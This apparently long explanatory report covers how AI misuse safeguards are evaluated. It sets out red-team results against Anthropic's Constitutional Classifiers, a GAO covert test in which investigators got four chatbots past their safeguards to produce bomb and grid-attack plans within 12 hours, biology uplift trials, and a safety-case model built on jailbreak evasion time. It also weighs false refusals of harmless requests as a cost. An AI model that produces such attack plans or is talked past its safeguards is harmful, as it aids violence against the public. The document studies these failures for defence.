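The false refusal rate also misses people who stop asking. A researcher who is wrongly refused several times may switch to another company's model, and their requests then disappear from the first company's data. The rate can therefore fall because the people who were wrongly refused have left.

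### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported all three kinds of figures for one defence. The defence uses one classifier to screen what the user types and another to screen the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block on subjects such as chemical weapons. A language model then generated examples of allowed and blocked content, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them.

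Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found such a method.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is a strong result, but one may still have existed. As a statistical rule of thumb, something that hasn't happened in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. If we treat each hour as a trial, the result is compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 1,000 hours of similar effort. A thousand people of similar skill would put in that much effort if each spent an hour attacking a product.

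The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then built an improved version and tested it automatically against 10,000 AI-generated attack prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals in real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

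These figures describe two versions of the safeguard. The prototype withstood the 3,000 hours of attack, and the improved version had the low false refusal rate. Refusing more is one way to become harder to jailbreak, so we can't assume that the improved version, which refuses less, would hold up as well as the prototype. People later bypassed the defence.

### The US government's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, to study how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Unlike the Constitutional Classifiers trial, these tests used finished products, so the testers faced whatever combination of safeguards each company had switched on.

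Experts helped GAO choose two scenarios, a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D. It didn't disclose which company was which, so readers can't use the results to rank the companies.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on GAO's findings, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They started with test prompts from published sources, including academic studies, and all four platforms resisted these. The investigators then wrote their own follow-ups. GAO ended a test when the platform produced potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours without any, so a platform could pass by producing none for the equivalent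 of three eight-hour days.

GAO obtained attack plans from every platform in under 12 hours, using what it calls common techniques for getting past safeguards. The safeguards did respond in every test, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account.

Some companies responded too late to withhold anything. Brinsa reports that one suspended the covert account after testing ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing. GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. Even a late suspension could help in a real case, because someone with a plan still has to carry it out, and a company that notices in time can warn the police. GAO's tests stopped at the plan, so they couldn't measure that kind of protection.

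### Checking whether the plans would work

A tester who only reads an answer can easily mistake confident nonsense for dangerous advice. Besides reading the answers, GAO's investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They found and photographed materials that the platforms had suggested, checked whether buying them would trigger any reporting requirement, and visited the proposed locations. They didn't build a device, and they couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

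*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the checks found mistakes in the plans. One put roads in the wrong places, and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO nevertheless judged the information viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out a plan made with it. Bad weather, traffic or the police could still make an attack fail.

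The mistakes make the plans worse, but perhaps not by much, since an attacker could discover a wall the same way GAO did. It would be more reassuring if the experts had found errors that only an expert could correct. GAO understandably published few technical details, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement of how serious the remaining gaps were.

### Three deficient answers in 325

According to Mascaro, Anthropic responded that it took the finding seriously and accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but that it couldn't verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models and said it continues to improve them. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged that work remains.

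In its letter to GAO, as Brinsa describes it, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy expectations. GAO counted the test as a failure of the safeguards. Both can be correct, because GAO judged all the information it had obtained from the platform together rather than each response separately.

Part of the explanation is that an attacker needs only a few bad answers. If each response independently had a 0.9% chance of being deficient, the chance of at least one deficient response would pass 50% after about 75 responses and reach 95% after 325. The failure rate also depends on how many harmless questions the tester includes. If the investigators had added 325 of them, the rate would have fallen below 0.5%, although ChatGPT would have revealed the same information.

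A harmful plan can also be made entirely from acceptable answers. A chatbot may properly tell one person when a festival starts and another where the nearest car park is, but one person planning an attack could collect both facts, along with others. A reviewer who looks at each response separately could approve all of them.

The reviewers also applied different tests. OpenAI checked responses against its policy, while GAO asked whether someone could use the information to carry out an attack. A company's policy may allow information that helps an attacker because the same information helps many more people who aren't attackers.

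The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the plan needed the three deficient responses, OpenAI could concentrate on preventing answers like those. If the plan would have been viable without them, a filter that checks one response at a time wouldn't have been enough, and OpenAI would need a monitor that considers the whole conversation. GAO and OpenAI could find out by removing the three responses and asking the same experts to judge what was left.

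To learn whether a misuser got what they wanted, an evaluator should score the whole conversation. This may miss someone who spreads the work over several conversations or accounts, so for some harms the evaluator should score everything one person obtained. Scoring individual responses is still useful to an engineer who wants to know which filter failed and where.

### How far the covert test can be generalised

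Investigators tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Getting past a platform's safeguards once proves that they can fail under those conditions, but gives very little idea of how often. One success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Four successes on four platforms make it hard to believe that such failures are rare across the industry, but they don't establish how often any one company's safeguards fail.

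The times are also rough. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The difference between AISI's seven hours and GAO's 12 doesn't show that the safeguards improved, because the tasks differed. AISI's experts were looking for one method that would work across many requests about biological misuse. GAO's investigators needed only one plan, for a different kind of attack, and could stop as soon as they had it.

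All the tests took place in spring 2026, and the companies say they have since improved their models and safeguards. Only repeating the tests could show whether the changes worked. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request but redacted specific results and model information from the published version to prevent misuse. This makes it difficult for anyone else to run the same tests on newer models. GAO could repeat them, ideally with several investigators for each platform and scenario to also measure how much the results depend on the person asking.

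Repeating the tests would also help show whether misuse of the technology is a "growing risk", as GAO concluded. That may well be true, but four tests in one season can't establish a trend. GAO also didn't report how often the chatbots refused harmless requests. A chatbot that refused to discuss electricity at all would have passed the grid test, despite refusing legitimate questions from electricians.

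The lack of a comparison group is the most important gap for judging the danger. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says that the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured the hours, but the weeks or months are an estimate, because it didn't time a second group of investigators working on the same scenarios with a search engine. If that group had needed a month, the safeguards would have failed to withhold something valuable, but the same four bypasses would matter much less if it had needed only two days.

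## Measuring how much AI help adds to what people can do

GAO's tests stopped at the plan, so they couldn't show whether anyone could have carried it out. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red teaming in general for a similar reason. The exercises end once the AI produces harmful content, so they don't show whether a user could have acted on it, or how far the same user would have got with a search engine.

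### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. One arm might get an AI system as well as the internet, while the control arm gets only the internet. If participants chose their own arm, the people who picked AI might also be better with computers, which could explain their results. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average, so a large difference in success probably comes from the AI.

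Researchers should set the standard of success, the main outcome and the analysis before anyone sees the results, and register the last two. The people who judge the results should be blinded, meaning they don't know which group each result came from, because their expectations could sway them. Blinding can only be partial here, since participants know whether they have a chatbot.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose an uplift ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If 10% of people succeed with AI and 5% without, the ratio is 2. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that AI has made the task newly possible. In a small trial, though, an infinite ratio may be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a control group of 20 succeeds.

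Luck affects every such ratio, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. An interval from 0.5 to 4 would fit anything from AI halving people's success to quadrupling it, so reporting "no uplift" would be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how much uplift would be worrying, then checking whether the data rule it out.

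It would be irresponsible to have volunteers make a dangerous virus, so trials use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Their results are therefore also proxies for how much AI would help with the dangerous task.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

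An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus. The study also included a warm-up task in measuring liquids and a final task in measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each sample came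 from.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet arm (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

| Task | Success rate with AI divided by rate without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
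| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

AI came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm (P = 0.059). The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But that subgroup excludes everyone who gave up, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result near the usual 0.05 threshold isn't very surprising.

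After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 86% probability that the true effect was positive.

They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm was ahead at all but one, the final step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because each arm had the same people at every step, and an arm that happened to include a few more capable people would lead at most steps. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if they didn't finish.

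### Little uplift, or too few completions to tell

Some people took the trial as evidence that chatbots add little to what a novice can do in a laboratory, and the participants' own experience supports this. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and AI users' belief that AI was helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks. People who used AI more didn't do significantly better at cell culture.

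The main result also rules out a very large uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might be a safety concern, and the upper end of the interval is well below 5.

But the main result is based on only nine completions. If three more people in the AI arm had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

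The trial therefore can't distinguish between no uplift and a doubling. Whether a doubling would matter depends on the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That is their opinion, as the trial didn't measure the link between laboratory skill and harm.

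The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they completed separate exercises instead of one continuous process. A lone attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole process, and we don't know how much AI would help with that.

### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

If novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better chatbots might not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans gave another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks of the novices who had access to AI.

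They concentrated on molecular cloning, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested other pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method to join the pieces. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did (41%).

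The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab, so we can't assume that 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice. But choosing the pieces is a computational problem, and the chatbots often got it wrong. This could help explain why the AI arm did slightly worse than the internet arm at cloning.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) also warns against relying on inexperience for protection, and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since over half the internet arm managed cell culture without a teacher, more than the researchers had expected. However, very few people in either arm completed all three core tasks.

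### Novices answering biology questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do at a computer. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science or engineering background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who could program, each worked only with AI or only without it, typically on a single coding task.

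AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The headline result says they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts working without AI scored 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90.

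AI didn't help on every task. In a long virology design exercise, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest AI didn't help there because both groups received a research paper containing most of what they needed. In another task, evading a screening system, neither group scored any points.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This figure comes from notes participants wrote about their work, not from a question about safeguards. An AI model labelled the notes that mentioned trouble with refusals or safety filters, and found no such mention for 89.6% of participants. Some of them may have met refusals without writing about them. Others may not have asked for anything a safeguard was supposed to block, since several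 of the problem sets covered ordinary biology.

The safeguards did sometimes intervene. When Zhang and colleagues gave the long virology exercise to four models without a human, two of them refused most or all of the requests. The 89.6% is still a reason for concern because it suggests that safeguards rarely hindered people, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous help the safeguards let through.

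### Why the two studies disagree

A novice can get credit on a multiple-choice question by copying a chatbot's answer. On several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, models working alone beat novices using AI, so some novices would have done better by changing the model's answers less. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which combines many experiments on people working with AI, found that AI help improved performance by a wide margin when the AI alone was better than the person alone, but not when the person was better. In laboratory work, a chatbot had no such advantage because it couldn't handle cells or liquids.

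The studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues' participants could succeed on each question separately, while Hong and colleagues counted a success only when someone completed three difficult tasks. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on each of three tasks from 40% to 50%, and success on one doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%, but a trial with about 75 people per arm would probably miss the difference.

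Whether people work at a computer or in a laboratory only partly explains how much AI helps, as the chatbots' mistakes in choosing DNA show. The age of the models matters too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two studies that used earlier models and, like the Zhang study, involved work that people could do at a computer. An OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4 in planning biological threats, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans.

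### How far the mid-2025 results still hold

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The older models also did much worse on poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. Uplift would therefore likely be larger in a new laboratory trial, but only a trial with people could show how much larger.

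Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial that compared two newer models, Reflection's Beam and Kimi K3, by asking 20 novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Beam gave less assistance by the scoring system used, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial doesn't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers material uplift to novices, because comparing two models can't show whether either is more useful than a search engine, and 20 people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Reflection says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

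The 527-person evaluation of attack plans described earlier was far larger, but it also judged plans and not laboratory work. The Active Site trial is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 chatbots for eight weeks. Its upper limit of 2.62 shouldn't reassure anyone about the models of late 2026, or about users with more training. The finding that laboratory work is hard for beginners will probably stay true for longer, because it doesn't depend on the model.

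Trials will always lag somewhat behind the models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, and running trials when the prediction crosses a threshold. Researchers would first need results from several trials to learn how scores relate to uplift, and judging by the Active Site trial, the relationship may be weak.

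### A trial that would measure the safeguard

Active Site's trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off. That was a reasonable way to measure the hazard, meaning how much the models could add if the classifiers didn't interfere, but the trial provides no evidence about whether the classifiers work.

Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on but had no group using the same models without them. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of safeguards by testing AI biology assistants on benchmarks. It separates refusals by the model's provider from blocks by a filter added afterwards, which an ordinary refusal rate combines. In both setups that met the study's standard, the provider's refusals accounted for the success and the added filter contributed nothing. Mahato says claims about what people can do would require other evidence.

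A trial with three arms could supply it. Participants would get the internet only, AI with safeguards, or AI without safeguards. Suppose 5%, 6% and 10% of them complete the task:

- The hazard is the difference between AI without safeguards and the internet only, or five percentage points.
- The safeguards remove the difference between the two AI arms, or four points.
- The uplift that gets past the safeguards is the remaining one point.

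In this example the safeguards remove 80% of the uplift. Both AI arms should use the same models and interface, so that the safeguards are the only difference. Participants in the arm with safeguards should be free to try jailbreaks, including published ones, because real misusers would. If the company normally bans accounts after repeated blocked requests, it should do so in the trial.

If the trial uses a harmless virus, a classifier designed to block help with dangerous ones may ignore questions about it. The two AI arms would then perform equally well, however good the classifier was. The developer could extend the classifier to block help with the harmless virus too, but the trial would then test a close copy of the safeguard instead of the one in the product. The researchers would have to check that the copy blocks about as well as the original.

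The researchers would also have to decide what "internet only" includes, because misusers can now download capable open-weight models. If the control arm had the best of these and 9% of its members succeeded, a safeguard on the company's own model could remove at most one point of uplift. The AI arms would need access to the same open-weight model to keep the comparison fair. Running the trial with and without that model would show how much less the safeguard achieves when misusers can switch to it.

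### How many people the trial would need

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. They usually choose a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference. They also choose the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and 80% is common. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with an average of *p̄*, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

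*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.05, *p*₂ = 0.10 and *p̄* = 0.075, the top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives 435 people per arm. Three arms would need 1,305 people, more than eight times as many as Active Site had. At the same cost per person, the trial would cost about $16 million, though some costs wouldn't grow with the number of participants.

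Other comparisons need very different numbers:

| Success rates compared | Power | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 80% | 435 |
| 5% and 10% | 95% | About 720 |
| 6% and 10% | 80% | About 720 |
| 5% and 6% | 80% | About 8,200 |
| 55% and 69%, as in cell culture | 80% | About 200 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. In the three-arm example, a study would need about 720 people per arm, even at 80% power, to distinguish 6% from 10% and so show that the safeguards helped at all. Detecting the one percentage point of uplift that remained despite the safeguards would take more than ten times as many people. A company could therefore have good evidence that its safeguards reduce uplift long before it could show that they remove nearly all of it.

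Researchers could use fewer participants by choosing an outcome that more people reach, such as cell culture, or by giving participants more time to finish. But an easier outcome is further from the harm. Growing cells is only one of the skills an attacker would need, and a safeguard that doesn't affect people's success at growing cells might still prevent them from completing the later steps.

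## Estimating how much harm a safeguard prevents

To estimate the deaths or losses that a safeguard prevents, an evaluator needs the results of an uplift trial and also has to know how many people attempt an attack, how long they keep trying and how much damage a successful attack does. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these in a simple model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the model as one possible way to get from red-team results to a release decision. Such methods are new, and the Frontier Model Forum reports only that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore them.

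The model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

### The model step by step

The model needs six inputs:

- *a* is the number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, in deaths or money.
- *T* is the time an attacker invests. It varies from person to person, so the model uses a distribution, *f*(*t*).
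- *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after investing time *t*. There is one curve for attackers without the AI system and another for attackers who use it with no safeguards.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per month if nothing blocked them.
- *E*(*r*) is the extra time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

Threat experts estimate the first three and the curve without AI. They use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the unprotected curve and *Q*. Red teaming provides the estimate of the extra time *E*.

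Risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The evaluator calculates the harm per year in a world without the AI system and in a world with the protected system. Clymer and colleagues call the difference uplift, which in their model is the same thing as marginal risk.

The paper's formula for the risk without AI appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for people who have the unprotected AI, but it should clearly use the curve for people without AI. The paper defines that curve but doesn't use it in any of its four equations. As printed, the formula implies that releasing a protected model could never add risk, because attackers slowed by safeguards can't do better than attackers who have the unprotected AI.

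The remaining step is to work out the success curve for the protected system. An attacker who would have made *r* requests in *r*/*Q* months now needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) months to get equally far:

*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

If getting past the safeguards takes two months, an attacker who has worked for three months has the same chance of success as an unhindered attacker after one month.

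### A worked example

Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year at some attack, and each success kills 1,000 people. Half of the novices spend one month, 35% spend three months and 15% spend a year. All the numbers are invented. The chance of success starts at zero and rises in a straight line between the points in the table.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
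|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 35% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 15% | 1% | 5% | 4.1% |

Without AI, the average chance of success is 0.35 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 1% = 0.185%. Multiplying by 10 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success gives 18.5 expected deaths a year. With unprotected AI, the average chance is 1.2%, which gives 120 expected deaths, so the uplift is 101.5 deaths a year.

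The last column assumes that the safeguard delays every attacker by two months before the AI is of any use. Attackers with one month to spare get no help from the AI, those with three months get one month of help, and those with a year get ten. Expected deaths fall to about 68.7 and the uplift falls to 50.2, so the safeguard removes about half of the uplift.

The safeguard works by wasting attackers' time, so it does least against the most patient ones, who were already the most dangerous. Attackers who work for one month lose all of their uplift and those who work for three months lose 89%, but those who work for a year lose only 22%. The year-long attackers make up just 15% of the total but account for 47 of the 50 remaining deaths.

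The expected 68.7 deaths a year is an average. Each year has roughly a 1 in 15 chance of at least one successful attack, and most years have no deaths.

The fourth equation also needs a correction when evasion takes very long. If it took a year, the equation would reduce every attacker's chance to zero, and releasing the AI would seem to save 18.5 lives a year. Real attackers would stop using the AI and work without it, so an evaluator should never let the protected curve fall below the curve without AI. With that correction, the example gives these results:

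| Time needed to evade the safeguard | Expected deaths per year | Uplift | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 101.5 | 0% |
| 7 hours | 118.7 | 100.2 | 1% |
| 1 month | 89.3 | 70.8 | 30% |
| 2 months | 68.7 | 50.2 | 51% |
| 6 months | 38.5 | 20 | 80% |
| 9 months or more | 18.5 | 0 | 100% |

The seven-hour row uses roughly the time that AISI's experts needed to break the stronger of their two models. Counting a month as 160 working hours, this delay would remove about 1% of the uplift in this example, which seems small for a 40-fold improvement. The delay may be much longer for novices. If they took 40 times as long as the experts, they would need 1.75 months. The delay also recurs if the developer keeps fixing jailbreaks, which is why *E* depends on the number of requests.

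Everyday refusals probably delay people by much less than seven hours. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the participants with AI encountered a refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

### Measuring the evasion time

To estimate *E*, experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the attack. Red-team members try to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each red-team member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

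Some safeguards, such as account bans, are awkward to test this way, because banned testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose telling testers when they would have been banned and adding time to their score instead. To find out how much time to add, a second red team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks.

In the paper's imaginary product, the developer retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a new jailbreak could rush through all the requests before the next update, whereas a real attacker might have a use for only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests.

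Keeping a separate curve for each tester matters because an average would hide the fastest. In the worked example, suppose half the attackers evade the safeguard immediately and the other half need four months. The average is still two months, but expected deaths rise from 68.7 to about 86 because the faster attackers add more risk than the slower ones remove.

### The safety case

A developer can build a safety case around the model. It first sets a limit on the harm it will accept, then argues for three main claims:

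1. The AI system can't push risk above the limit except by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. As long as the safeguards and the company's policies are in place, risk along that route stays below the limit.
3. The safeguards will stay in place.

The second claim needs the most support. The developer has to show that the test requests resemble real ones, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the product, that the testers are at least as skilled as attackers, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. It also has to show that its estimates err toward overstating risk, and that it will fix problems in time.

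The argument depends on about ten claims. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a safety case is quantified, high confidence in its conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim it depends on. If each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 60%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim. The claims probably aren't independent, since the same experts vouch for several of them, so the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. If one claim is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true.

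Expert assessment is the only evidence listed for several of the claims. The Active Site trial gives some idea of how far off experts can be. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, came closer with 8% and 16%, though they knew less about laboratories.

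Overestimating attackers can lead a developer to release a model that adds more risk than the limit allows. This may happen if experts overestimate what novices can do without AI, because the estimated uplift will then be too low. Overestimating what novices can do with AI is the safer mistake, since it makes the estimated uplift too high.

The paper supports the third claim with the company's commitments and a judgement that outsiders probably can't remove the safeguards. Neither would stop the company itself from loosening a filter because customers complained about false refusals.

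### How long a developer has after a bypass

Since people may publish new jailbreaks after release, the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing while the product is available. Its red team searches the internet for jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. When the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

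The paper calls the one-month response time arbitrary, but checks it with a simulation. In the simulation, attackers start at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. With the paper's example settings, risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak, so a one-month response is fast enough.

The worked example shows where the delay comes from. Suppose a free bypass appears and every attacker hears about it immediately. Someone who got past the safeguard months ago gains nothing, because they have already lost the two months. Someone with three months to spend who is still stuck after the first will now have two months of useful help instead of one, which raises their chance of success from 0.2% to 0.6%. If we count each success at the end of the attempt, uplift rises like this:

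| Months since the bypass appeared | Uplift, in expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.2 |
| 1 | 60.2 |
| 2 | 74.2 |
| 3 | 88.2 |
| 12 | 101.5 |

After a year, the full 101.5 has returned and the safeguard no longer has any effect. Whether a month is fast enough depends on how close the developer was to its limit. It would have a little over two months with a limit of 75, but about two weeks with a limit of 55.

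The month also starts only when the developer identifies the problem. In the paper's simulation, that leaves the developer two months to notice the bypass. That should be plenty if someone posts it on social media, but may not be if a small group keeps it secret.

Attackers keep the answers they got before a bypass was fixed. The model assumes that attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and wouldn't benefit much from more. But an attacker who expects the bypass to be fixed could spend a weekend collecting every answer they might need over the next year. If many attackers did this, even a quick fix would prevent much less harm than the simulation suggests.

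The simulation suits attacks that take weeks or months of work with the AI, but some harms leave the developer less than a month to respond. GAO's investigators got their attack plans in under 12 hours, and a fraudster may need only one good message. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't work well when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. For such threats, a safeguard has to work the first time, and the promise of a later fix adds little to the safety case.

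### Where the assumptions could fail

The test requests have to resemble what attackers would ask. If they are all openly harmful, the safeguards may block them but let through the innocent-looking questions that a careful attacker would use. *Script Kiddie Uplift* found that the ten models it studied rarely refused when a user asked for help one step at a time, even though they recognised the safety concerns when evaluated separately. For requests like these, *E* might be close to zero.

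Clymer and colleagues reduce this problem by letting testers reword or split up a request, since only the information they obtain counts. Testers can also begin with the easiest requests, while an attacker needs the answers in a useful order. The people who build the safeguards don't see the requests beforehand. These are good precautions, but they can't help with a route to harm that nobody thought to include. Such an omission is more likely for cyberattacks, which can take many forms, than for a threat with only a few known routes.

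The red team also has to be at least as good as the attackers. The paper recommends hiring skilled contractors, paying them for each success, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. These testers should be better than the average novice. But novices can copy published jailbreaks, and a team of 20 may miss one that somebody among 100,000 users finds. The continuing search for published jailbreaks is supposed to catch such cases, so the safety case depends more on that search than on the test before release.

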